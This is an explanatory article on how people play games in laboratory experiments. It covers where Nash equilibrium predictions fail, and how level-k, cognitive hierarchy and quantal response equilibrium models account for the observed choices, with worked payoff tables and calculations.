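# How People Play Games in the Laboratory: Where Nash Equilibrium Fails and Whether Set-Valued Theories Predict Better

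## Nash equilibrium, its refinements and how games are run in the laboratory

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. Its standard prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. John Nash introduced the concept in 1950, and economists use it to analyse auctions, price competition and bargaining. Experimenters have tested it since the 1950s by paying people to play small games and comparing their choices with the prediction. People often depart from the prediction in regular ways. Some theorists have responded with models of how players err or misjudge each other. More recently, others have proposed theories that predict a region of behaviour instead of a single point.

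### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Economists usually write a simple game as a table. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, uses the example of a team whose output depends on the lowest effort among its workers. With two workers, each chooses high or low effort without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are the payoffs to the worker who picks the row, and the other worker's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

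| | Other worker: high effort | Other worker: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 5 | 0 |
| **Low effort** | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a worker thinks the other will choose high effort with probability *q*. The expected payoff of a choice is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the other worker's choices. It is 5*q* for high effort and 3 for low effort. The best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, which is high effort if *q* is above 0.6 and low effort if *q* is below 0.6.

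In some games, a player's best choice does not depend on what they expect the other player to do. If low effort paid 6 instead of 3 against a hard-working partner, it would pay more than high effort whatever the partner did (6 against 5, or 3 against 0). High effort would then be a dominated choice, one that does worse than some alternative in every case. The game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two workers who each avoid the dominated choice get 3 apiece when they could have had 5. Crawford (2001) reviews the evidence in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* and reports that people playing a game for the first time seldom pick dominated choices. They are much worse at repeating this reasoning, which means striking out the opponent's dominated choices, then any of their own that become dominated as a result, and so on. Most manage three or four rounds at best. The Prisoner's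 Dilemma is harder to interpret because many players do cooperate in it, and whether they are making a mistake depends on whether they care only about the money.

A mixed strategy is a plan that picks among choices with set probabilities. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, treated mixed strategies as points in a simplex, the space of all probability distributions over a player's choices. With three choices it is a triangle whose corners stand for playing one choice for certain. In this notation, a profile of strategies *s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *t*,

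payoff to *i* from (*s*ᵢ, others' *s*) ≥ payoff to *i* from (*t*, others' *s*).

The effort game has three equilibria: both workers choose high effort, both choose low effort, or each chooses high effort with probability 0.6. In the mixed equilibrium, both choices have an expected payoff of 3, so neither worker gains by switching. In any equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to choices that earn the highest expected payoff, so a player who randomises must be indifferent between those choices. Each worker's probability of high effort is therefore determined by the other worker's payoffs rather than their own, because 0.6 is the probability that makes the other worker indifferent.

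Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium. He defined a procedure that starts from any profile of mixed strategies and computes, for each choice of each player, how much more it would earn than the player's current mix, counting zero if it would earn no more. The procedure adds these gains to the current probabilities and rescales each player's probabilities to sum to one. It is a continuous map from the space of profiles into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. At that profile every gain must be zero, because each player uses at least one choice that earns no more than the mix as a whole and so has no gain to add. If any of the player's other choices had a positive gain, rescaling would shrink the first one's probability and the profile would change. Since every gain is zero, no player can do better by changing strategy alone,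 so the profile is an equilibrium. The proof does not show how players would find such a profile, or which one they would find if there are several.

### The two assumptions inside the definition

Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose the best option given their beliefs, and that their beliefs about the other players are correct. Mailath calls these assumptions maximization and consistency. In his example, a worker named Bruce chooses high effort because he expects high effort from everyone else, while his colleague Sheila chooses low effort because she expects low effort from everyone else. Each responds optimally to a belief and makes a choice that belongs to some equilibrium, but together they are not in equilibrium because both beliefs are false.

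Choices alone are therefore often not enough to tell which assumption has failed, so some experimenters also ask players what they expect. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, point out that Nash defined equilibrium in terms of choices alone and left the correctness of beliefs implicit. Modellers have tended to relax only one of the two assumptions. Quantal response equilibrium lets players make mistakes but keeps their beliefs correct, while the level-k model has players respond perfectly to beliefs that may be wrong.

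Correct beliefs are the harder assumption to defend. For the table above, it seems convincing that the workers could talk beforehand and agree on high effort, but Mailath repeats an objection by the game theorist Robert Aumann to relying on such agreements. Suppose low effort paid 4 instead of 3 when the partner works hard. Each worker would then gain from the partner's high effort whatever they did themselves, so even a worker who intended to slack would have a reason to promise hard work, and the promise would carry no information. Another defence is that any theory that uniquely predicts play, and that the players know, must predict a Nash equilibrium, but this assumes we already have such a theory. Mailath concludes that the best available justification is that people learn correct beliefs by seeing how others behave.

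### Why theorists added refinements

Some Nash equilibria look unreasonable even in theory. The standard example comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent, a chain store, decides whether to fight the entrant or acquiesce. The first number in each cell is the entrant's payoff and the second is the incumbent's.

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent acquiesces |
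|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Entrant enters** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Entering and acquiescing is a Nash equilibrium because the entrant gets 3 by entering and 2 by staying out, while the incumbent gets 1 by acquiescing and 0 by fighting. Staying out and fighting is also a Nash equilibrium. If the incumbent would fight, the entrant gets 2 by staying out and 0 by entering, and if the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whether it would fight or acquiesce. But if the incumbent assigns any probability *p* above zero to entry, its expected payoff is *p* higher from acquiescing than from fighting. Fighting is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than acquiescing and sometimes worse, and it is a best response only if the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out.

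Selten first approached the problem by treating the game as a sequence of moves. Once the entrant has entered, a fight would hurt the incumbent too, so the threat to fight is not credible. Selten's 1965 condition, subgame perfection, rules out equilibria that rely on such threats. It cannot be applied to a payoff table, which does not show who moves first, and he later found it too weak for some games. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and proposed a stricter condition.

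Trembling-hand perfection supposes that every player has a small chance of picking each of the other choices by mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if there is at least one sequence of such error-prone play, with the chances of error shrinking to zero, along which each player's equilibrium strategy remains a best response. The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight entry fails this test, because even the smallest chance of accidental entry makes acquiescing better for the incumbent. Nash had noticed the same kind of fragility in 1951. In one of his examples, each player gets 1 if both choose their first option and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the second option is an equilibrium, which he labelled an instance of instability.

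Perfection allows any pattern of mistakes, including ones in which a player is more likely to make a disastrous mistake than a mild one. Roger Myerson's properness (1978) rules these patterns out by requiring that, as mistakes become rarer, a worse mistake becomes infinitely less likely than a milder one.

Goeree and García-Pola (2023) argue in *S Equilibrium* that both conditions are too weak because a single suitable sequence of mistakes is enough to satisfy them. They give a three-player game with a mixed equilibrium that is perfect, but only if the players' beliefs lie exactly on a curve inside the triangle of possible beliefs. Off the curve, some choice is strictly better than the others, so the mixture is no longer a best response. When they ran the game, the observed choices and beliefs did not support this equilibrium.

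Refinements also do not rule out any equilibrium in the effort game. High effort is strictly the best reply to high effort, and low effort to low effort, so small mistakes do not change either best reply. The mixed equilibrium already gives every choice positive probability. All three equilibria are therefore perfect and proper, and we need observation to learn which of them, if any, real workers would reach.

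### Equilibrium as reasoning and as a resting point

Before running a test, an experimenter has to decide what the equilibrium is meant to describe. Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis contains two answers. The mathematician Harold Kuhn notes in Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, that neither appears in anything else Nash published.

One interpretation of Nash equilibrium is that players reach it by reasoning. They are rational, they know the game and know that the others are rational, and each works out what to do before play begins. The other, which Nash called the "mass action" interpretation, is that players reach it through experience. A large population of people fills each role, and they meet at random, again and again. They need not understand the game well, because they go by what has worked in the past. Equilibrium is the state at which the population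 stops changing. *Whither Game Theory* gives the example of commuters choosing a route to work. If the side streets were faster than the highway, some drivers would switch, and switching would continue until the advantage was gone, without anyone solving a system of equations. On this interpretation, a mixed strategy can be the share of drivers on each road.

The two readings of Nash equilibrium require different experiments. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that a test should approximate the assumptions of the interpretation being tested. The first reading requires a game played once, with the rules and payoffs made public. The second requires many rounds against changing partners, with feedback. Only the later rounds test its prediction, so first-round play that departs from equilibrium is not evidence against equilibrium as a resting point. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The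 Nash equilibrium*, note that players often miss the equilibrium when they first see a game, even in games where they soon converge to it, and that in other games equilibrium predicts poorly however long they play.

### The first experiments

Experiments on equilibrium are as old as the concept. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran the game that became the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that Nash's prediction could fail, and their players did often cooperate. One example in Nash's 1951 paper has a mixed equilibrium and two in which both players make a definite choice. One of these two is better for the first player and the other is better for the second, and Nash remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" one of them. That equilibrium is the safer of the two, because a player who aims for it loses at most 1 if the other player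 does something else, while a player who aims for the other equilibrium risks losing 4. In 1953 Nash published an experimental paper with Kalisch, Milnor and Nering. Selten named it as an inspiration for his first paper, a 1959 oligopoly experiment with Heinz Sauermann.

Most laboratory experiments on games still follow the form they took around 1960, with a small payoff table, a precise prediction and a count of the choices people make. Bernhardt Lieberman's *Human behavior in a strictly determined 3 × 3 matrix game* (1960) tested whether intelligent people behave "as the game theory models require". "Strictly determined" means that in this game of pure conflict the theory gives each side a definite choice, with no randomising, so Lieberman could compare the observed choices with an unambiguous prediction. Goeree and García-Pola place Lieberman first in their list of studies in which play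 departed from equilibrium.

Selten remarked that game theory is for proving theorems, not for playing games. He seems to have meant that theories of rational play and theories of actual behaviour do separate jobs. In his *Foreword* to Selten's collected essays, Roth (1999) describes how Selten worked out what ideally rational players would do and, when people in his own experiments did something else, proposed different theories for them. On this view, a failed prediction counts against the theorems as descriptions of behaviour but does not make them false.

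### How a laboratory game is run

Early results were hard to compare. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed the contradictory levels of cooperation in earlier experiments mainly to differences in technique. Experimental economists have since settled on a fairly uniform procedure.

Players are paid according to their results. Riedl (2011), in *Experimental Economics*, explains why, drawing on Vernon Smith's theory of induced value. The experimenter wants the payoffs in the table to be what motivates the players. Money can achieve this if players prefer more of it to less, their earnings depend on their decisions, and nothing else about the situation matters much to them. Without payment, choices are noisier and people are more generous.

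The last of Smith's conditions is the most doubtful, because people also care about fairness and about how others treat them. Weibull builds his main criticism on this. Payoffs in game theory stand for preferences over outcomes, while the experimenter controls only the cash. A departure from the prediction therefore shows only that at least one assumption about preferences, rationality or knowledge is false, and he considers most claims that subjects have violated Nash equilibrium premature. In the chain-store table, for example, if the incumbent would rather give up 1 to punish an entrant than not, fighting after entry is a best response and the threat is credible. The criticism has less force in abstract games with no obvious kind or unkind choice, which is one reason to use them.

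Neutral wording and anonymity help to keep other motives out. One set of instructions, *Appendix B: Baseline and TS Instructions*, invites people to an experiment in "interdependent decision making". They must pass an understanding test before continuing, and can then earn between $4 and $40 depending on their own and other participants' decisions. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much of a sum to give another, Riedl reports that the frequency of near-equal splits ranges from 4 to 44 per cent, depending mainly on how anonymous the players are to each other and to the experimenter. Economists also refuse to deceive their subjects, because players who doubt the stated rules may be responding to a different game.

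The experimenter must also choose how many rounds to run and who plays whom. A one-shot game shows how people reason without experience of the game. Random rematching gives players experience but little reason to try to influence a partner they may never meet again, and some designs guarantee that no two people meet twice. Fixed pairs let players reward, punish and teach each other, so the whole series becomes one long game, which can have equilibria that a single round does not.

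In an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Crawford describes, play depended heavily on whether subjects kept the same partner. They played a larger version of the effort game, with two players and seven effort levels. It has seven equilibria, in each of which the partners choose the same effort, and the highest is best for both. When subjects changed partners each round, over three or five rounds, efforts stayed widely scattered, with a mean between 4 and 5 and no trend. When pairs stayed together for seven rounds, 12 of the 14 reached the most efficient level, many after starting much lower. The payoff table was the same in both treatments.

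## Games played once

To test whether people reach equilibrium by reasoning, experimenters have them play an unfamiliar game once, without feedback. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt did this with ten games in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), running each game in two versions. In the "treasure" version, subjects played much as Nash equilibrium or one of its refinements predicts. In the other, Goeree and Holt changed a payoff in a way that should make no difference according to the theory, and behaviour changed substantially. Comparing the two versions helps to rule out confusion or carelessness as the explanation, since confused subjects should have missed the prediction in both.

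### Two games in which one payoff changes

In the traveller's dilemma, devised by the economist Kaushik Basu, two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty *R* to the player who claimed less. Suppose *R* is 5 and both plan to claim 300. One of them can do better by claiming 299 and receiving 299 + 5 = 304. The other then does better with 298, and the undercutting stops only when both claim 180. The same argument works for any penalty above 1 cent, so both claiming 180 is the only equilibrium whether *R* is 5 or 180.

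Fifty subjects made one choice with a penalty of *R* = 180 and another with *R* = 5, with other games in between. With the large penalty, close to 80 per cent claimed 180, the lowest amount allowed, and the average claim was 201. With the small penalty, about the same share claimed 300, the highest amount allowed, and the average was 280.

The penalty matters to anyone who is unsure what the other player will do. If the other player claims 180, a player who claims 300 earns 175 cents when *R* is 5, only 5 cents less than by claiming 180, but earns nothing when *R* is 180. If the other player claims 300 and *R* is 5, claiming 300 earns 115 cents more than claiming 180. With the small penalty, a little doubt about the opponent is enough to justify a high claim. In a Nash equilibrium there is no such doubt, because players' beliefs about each other are assumed to be correct.

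Goeree and Holt's other well-known pair uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *X*, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

The column player's payoffs are the same in every version. The row player must therefore always choose Top half the time in equilibrium, since only that mix leaves the column player indifferent. Changing *X* should affect only the column player. The percentages were:

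| *X* | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| 320 | 50 | 96 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 44 | 50 | 8 | 91 | 80 |

The row players' behaviour is an example of the own-payoff effect: people choose an option more often when its payoff to them rises, although in a mixed equilibrium only the opponent's payoffs should affect how often they choose it. When *X* was 320, 16 per cent of column players chose Left. This was fairly close to their equilibrium mix, but high enough to make Top the better choice for the row players, with an average payoff of 85 against 74 for Bottom.

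### The guessing game

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) used a game that shows more directly how far people reason. In groups of 15 to 18, each person chose a number from 0 to 100. Only the person who came closest to *p* times the group's average won a prize, which was 20 Deutschmarks, or about $13. Everyone knew *p*, which was 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three.

When *p* = 2/3, the target cannot exceed 66.7 because the average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 never does better than 66.7. Players who see this, and who trust the others to see it too, can conclude that the average will be at most 66.7 and the target at most 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the maximum target to 29.6 and then 19.8, and only a guess of zero survives every round.

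Nagel also gives a shorter proof that zero is the only equilibrium. Suppose someone sometimes chose a positive number in equilibrium, and let *k* be the highest number anyone chose. The target would be below *k*, so a player choosing *k* could improve their chances by choosing a lower number, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The average first guess was 27.05 with *p* = 1/2 and 36.73 with *p* = 2/3. Nobody in these sessions chose zero, and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. With *p* = 4/3, everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 100 are both equilibria, and the average was 60.12.

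Nagel proposed that people start from 50, the average of random guesses, and multiply by *p* once for each step of reasoning. With *p* = 2/3, one step gives 33.3, two steps give 22.2 and three give 14.8. Almost half the guesses in the sessions with *p* below 1 were close to one or two steps, and between 6 and 10 per cent of guesses in each condition were at three steps or more. She included *p* = 4/3 to check the starting point. With that value, someone who starts from 100, the highest possible average, stays there, while someone who starts from 50 moves up to 66.7 and then 88.9. Guesses clustered around the steps that start from 50.

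We cannot tell from a guess of 22 whether the player could have reasoned further, because the winning number in the sessions with *p* = 2/3 was about 25, and a guess of zero would have lost. In the two-player version, the lower guess always wins, so zero is the best choice whatever the other player does. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report an average guess of 54.2 in this version among 24 community college students, and 21.7 among 24 students at the California Institute of Technology, where zero was the most common guess. Many people therefore fail to find the best choice even when they don't need to predict what their opponent will do.

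The original result has held up. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, ran the game with *p* = 2/3 among 72 students in Virginia and found an average of 36.56. Each subject suggested a number to a teammate and wrote a message arguing for it, so the researchers could read the subject's reasoning. The 11 subjects they classed as not reasoning about others at all suggested 49.82 on average. The 35 subjects who described what unthinking players would do expected those players to guess 57.57 on average.

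### The 11–20 game

The guessing game is an imperfect way to count steps because a player who thinks most others, but not all, will stop at one step should guess a number between the steps. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which each step leads to a separate choice. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. Someone who ignores the opponent will naturally ask for 20. Someone who expects 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

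The game has a single symmetric equilibrium, which is mixed. A player who requests 20 gets 20 for certain. A player who requests 19 gets 19, plus 20 times the chance that the opponent requests 20, so the two requests are equally good only if that chance is 5 per cent. In the same way, the chance must be 10 per cent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16. The remaining 25 per cent goes to 15. A player who requested 14 would then get 19 on average, which is less than 20, so nobody requests that little.

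The percentages for 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory were:

| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| **Observed** | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Almost three quarters chose 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to three, two and one steps of reasoning from 20. Arad and Rubinstein then asked the students to explain their choices in writing. Almost all who chose 17, 18 or 19 described this kind of step-by-step reasoning, while those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed.

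People might stop at 17 because each further step costs a guaranteed shekel. Arad and Rubinstein removed that cost in another version, where every choice from 11 to 19 paid a guaranteed 17 shekels plus the possible bonus. Players still rarely went beyond three steps, and 19 became the most common choice. Arad and Rubinstein infer that people stop because they do not expect others to go beyond two steps.

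### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Two closely related models turn these steps into predictions. In the level-k model, a level-0 player does not think strategically. Modellers usually assume that such a player is equally likely to pick any option, unless one stands out, as 20 does in the 11–20 game. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on, with each player acting as if everyone else were exactly one level below. To predict what a group will do, modellers also need the share of players at each level, which they usually estimate from the data. For the 11–20 game, Arad and Rubinstein estimated 5 per cent at level 0, 13 at level 1, 39 at level 2 and 43 at level 3, and had to allow for players choosing at random about a third of the time.

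Camerer and colleagues changed the players' beliefs. In their cognitive hierarchy model, players who take *k* steps realise that the others are a mixture of people taking fewer steps, from 0 to *k* − 1. They know the relative sizes of these groups but overlook anyone who thinks as far as they do or further. If *f*(*h*) is the true share of players who take *h* steps, a *k*-step player believes that share to be

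*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)], for *h* below *k*.

The true shares follow a Poisson distribution,

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps. In this distribution the ratio of *f*(*k*) to *f*(*k* − 1) is τ/*k*, so each extra step is relatively rarer than the one before. Camerer and colleagues chose it because more steps make greater demands on working memory. A single number then fixes the whole distribution.

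With τ = 1.5, the model makes these predictions for the guessing game with *p* = 2/3:

| Steps | Share of players | Average they expect | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | random, 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | about 34 | about 23 |

A two-step player, for instance, thinks that 40 per cent of the others guess at random and 60 per cent guess 33.3, so they expect an average of 40 and guess 26.7. The predicted average for the whole group is 33.5, compared with Nagel's 36.73. Even players who take many steps never guess much below 22, because they expect some of the others to guess at random, whereas a level-4 player in the level-k model would guess 9.9.

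With the same value of τ, the model also predicts the own-payoff effect in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies. When *X* is 320, a one-step row player expects Left and Right to be equally likely, so Top has an expected payoff of 180 and Bottom 60. Row players who take more steps also choose Top, because they never expect Left to be rare enough to make Bottom better. One-step column players are indifferent, and those who take more steps expect Top and choose Right. The model predicts 89 per cent Top and 28 per cent Left, and Goeree and Holt observed 96 and 16. When *X* is 44, it predicts 11 per cent Top and 72 per cent Left, and they observed 8 and 80.

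The model can also select between equilibria where the refinements could not. In the effort game from the previous section, a one-step worker expects the partner to work hard half the time, so high effort has an expected payoff of 2.5 and low effort 3. Everyone who takes at least one step chooses low effort, and with τ = 1.5 the model predicts that 89 per cent of all workers do so.

Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to five collections of games, and it fitted better than Nash equilibrium in all five. The median of 60 estimates of τ was 1.55, and half of them lay between 0.98 and 2.21. In guessing games, τ was about 1 for chief executives and for a group of 80-year-olds, and 3.7 for game theorists.

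The cognitive hierarchy model also helps explain why equilibrium sometimes predicts well the first time people play a game. In market entry games, players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, and the number who enter closely tracks the size of the market. In the model, players who take more steps of reasoning enter when they expect too few others to do so, much as if they were moving after them. Zero-step players choose at random, which explains why too many players still enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

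### Choices that the step models miss

A model in which the shares of players at each level are adjustable can fit data without having predicted anything. Goeree and García-Pola show this with a two-player game in which choosing A against B pays 2, choosing B against A pays 1, and matching choices pay nothing. A level-1 player expects A and B to be equally likely and chooses A, because its expected payoff is 1 and B's is 0.5. A level-2 player therefore chooses B. If a proportion *q* of players are level 1 and the rest are level 2, the frequency of A is *q*. A modeller who sets the shares after seeing the results can match any frequency.

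If the levels follow a Poisson distribution, the frequency of A becomes ½ + ½e^(−τ)(1 − e^(−τ)), which always lies between 50 and 62.5 per cent, so results outside that range would count against the model. Goeree and García-Pola also tested level-k on two three-player games. At every level, it predicts the same behaviour in both games, but subjects' choices differed clearly between them even though their beliefs were similar.

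Changing the order of the numbers in the 11–20 game causes more trouble for the level-k model. In a 2018 version by Goeree and two co-authors, the numbers are in a row of boxes, and a player earns the bonus by picking the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. When the order is 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, and then 20, a level-1 player should choose 11, which is just left of 20, and a level-9 player should choose 19. But subjects mostly chose 19 and 20, and Wang and colleagues found the same in 2026.

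Hardly anyone reasons nine steps ahead, so there must be another explanation for the concentration on 19. In the original game, asking for 19 has a higher expected payoff than asking for 20 if the chance that the opponent asks for 20 is above 5 per cent. In the reordered game, the first step is down to 11, which has a higher expected payoff than 20 only if that chance is above 45 per cent. Players who allow for error in others therefore have good reason to avoid 11. Goeree and colleagues explain the result with noisy introspection, a model in which players at every level make mistakes and expect mistakes from others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the assumption that level-0 players choose 20 is also wrong. They classed 31 of their subjects as level 0 in this game, and only 12 of these chose 20.

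Other players do not fit the step models because they start from different beliefs. In *Heuristic centred-belief players*, Wolff (2025) asked pairs of people to each name a prize of 27, 30 or 33 euros, which they would receive only if the other person named a different one. In the symmetric equilibrium, players name these prizes with probabilities of 26, 34 and 40 per cent, but the observed shares were 31, 21 and 48 per cent. Level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and quantal response equilibrium (in which players err but hold correct beliefs about each other) all predict that the middle prize will be at least as popular as the lowest. In all 18 variants of the game that Wolff ran, people named the second-highest prize less often than in equilibrium.

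When Wolff asked participants what they expected, almost a quarter thought that the middle option was the most likely choice and that the others were about equally likely on either side. These participants accounted for the dip in the middle. In the 11–20 game, 28 per cent of them asked for less than 17, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Level-k would count such requests as four or more steps of reasoning, so Wolff's result supports Arad and Rubinstein's view that such requests are mostly guesses. Wolff also cites Georganas and colleagues (2015), who found that a person's estimated level in one family of games poorly predicts their level in another.

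In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) drew 1,500 new games based on the 11–20 game and found that language models given descriptions of level-k reasoning predicted people's first choices better than either the cognitive hierarchy model or Nash equilibrium.

First choices alone cannot show whether a departure from equilibrium will last. Nagel's groups played three more rounds and heard the results after each. In the sessions with *p* = 1/2, more than half the guesses in the fourth round were below 1. The median guess fell in every round, but the players had not started to reason more deeply, since two steps from the previous round's average remained the most common choice. In the traveller's dilemma, by contrast, Goeree and Holt report that claims stay high under the small penalty even when people play repeatedly.

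## Games replayed against changing opponents

If Nash equilibrium is where play settles, experience should move people towards it. It did in Nagel's guessing game but not in the traveller's dilemma with a small penalty. Experimenters test this over many rounds, either by randomly rematching players or by using a game of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so even fixed partners cannot gain by cooperating.

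### A card game of pure conflict

In 1987 the game theorist Barry O'Neill had 25 fixed pairs of students each play a card game 105 times. Each player held an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both showed one card at the same time. The first player won if both showed jokers or if they showed two different cards, neither of them a joker. Otherwise the second player won. Because a round could only be won or lost, players' attitudes to risk could not affect the prediction.

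In equilibrium each player shows the joker 40 per cent of the time and each of the other cards 20 per cent. Against that mix the first player wins 40 per cent of rounds with any card, because the joker beats only the other player's joker, and an ace beats the two and the three.

The averages were close to the predicted 40 per cent. First players chose the joker about 36 per cent of the time and second players about 43 per cent, and first players won about 41 per cent of rounds. The winning rate is weak evidence for equilibrium, though, because first players would have won 7 rounds in 16, or about 44 per cent, if everyone had picked the four cards equally often.

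Equilibrium also requires each choice to be independent of earlier rounds, because an opponent who notices a pattern can exploit it. Someone who strictly alternates between two options plays each half the time, as an even mix requires, but is completely predictable. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found strong correlation between players' successive choices. Several players' choices depended significantly on what their opponents had done before, and play did not approach equilibrium with experience. Brown and Rosenthal inferred that the players did not expect their opponents to use the equilibrium mix.

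O'Neill replied in 1991 that by the mid-1960s the theory had received so little support that laboratory tests had almost stopped. Compared with that record, averages within a few percentage points of the prediction were a good result. But they support equilibrium only as a description of how often people choose each card over a whole session, and they don't show that individuals randomise as the theory requires.

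### When one prize is larger

The equilibrium of O'Neill's game is close to choosing each option with equal probability, so different theories make similar predictions for it. In 1995 Jack Ochs studied a version of matching pennies in which one prize is four times as large as the others. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

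The game has only one equilibrium, in which row players choose Up with probability 50 per cent and column players choose Left with probability 20 per cent. Column players are indifferent only at that probability of Up, and row players are indifferent only at that probability of Left, since 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Over 52 rounds, row players drifted away from equilibrium before they came back. They chose Up 52.7 per cent of the time in the first 16 rounds, 57.3 per cent in the next 16 and 61.0 per cent in the 16 after that, then 45.5 per cent in the last four. Column players chose Left 36.6, 39.3, 30.2 and 28.5 per cent of the time in the same blocks, moving towards 20 per cent without reaching it. Row players had good reason to prefer Up, the option with the large prize. In the third block its expected payoff was 4 × 0.302 = 1.21, against 0.70 for Down. This is the own-payoff effect again, and it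 persisted through 48 rounds.

In 1999, Monica Capra and three co-authors ran the traveller's dilemma with claims between 80 and 200 cents and six different penalties, from 5 to 80 cents, for making the higher claim. Participants played ten rounds and were randomly rematched each round. The only equilibrium is for both players to claim 80, whatever the penalty. In the last five rounds, average claims were within about 5 cents of 80 when the penalty was 50 or 80 cents, but above 180 when it was 5 or 10 cents. Whether the same amount of practice brought players close to equilibrium therefore depended on the size of the penalty.

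### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. Its players err but know how often others err, and the more a mistake costs, the less often they make it. The usual version is the logit form, in which the probability of choosing option *j* is

*P*(*j*) = e^(λ*U*(*j*)) / [e^(λ*U*(1)) + e^(λ*U*(2)) + … + e^(λ*U*(*n*))]

where *U*(*j*) is the expected payoff of option *j* and *n* is the number of options. The number λ (lambda) is called the precision. If λ is zero, every option is equally likely. As λ grows, the best option takes a larger share. With two options the formula reduces to a statement about odds: the odds of choosing the first over the second are e^(λ × payoff difference).

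Each player's expected payoffs depend on the other player's probabilities, which depend on the first player's. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies the formula for both players at once, so it is a fixed point, like the profile in Nash's existence proof.

In Ochs's game, let *u* be the probability of Up and *l* the probability of Left. Up pays 4*l* and Down pays 1 − *l*, a difference of 5*l* − 1. Left pays 1 − *u* and Right pays *u*, a difference of 1 − 2*u*. The two conditions are

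*u*/(1 − *u*) = e^(λ(5*l* − 1)) and *l*/(1 − *l*) = e^(λ(1 − 2*u*)).

The Nash equilibrium, *u* = 1/2 and *l* = 1/5, is not a quantal response equilibrium at any finite λ. At those probabilities both players are indifferent, so each would choose each option half the time, and *l* would be 1/2 rather than 1/5. Column players choose Right more often than Left only if Right has the higher expected payoff, which requires the probability of Up to be above 1/2.

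Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, give the solution *u* = 5/7 and *l* = 2/7, which is easy to check by hand. The expected payoffs are then 8/7 for Up and 5/7 for Down, and 5/7 for Right and 2/7 for Left, so each player's better option is better by 3/7. Both players choose the better option with odds of 5 to 2, so the formula holds if e^(3λ/7) = 5/2, which gives λ = (7/3) × ln(5/2), or about 2.14.

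Solving the two conditions at other values of λ traces a path from random play to Nash equilibrium:

| λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2.14 | 71% | 29% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Infinite | 50% | 20% |

As players make fewer errors, the predicted frequency of Up rises well above 50 per cent and returns to it only when they hardly ever err, while the predicted frequency of Left falls throughout. Ochs's row players also played Up increasingly often, then less often.

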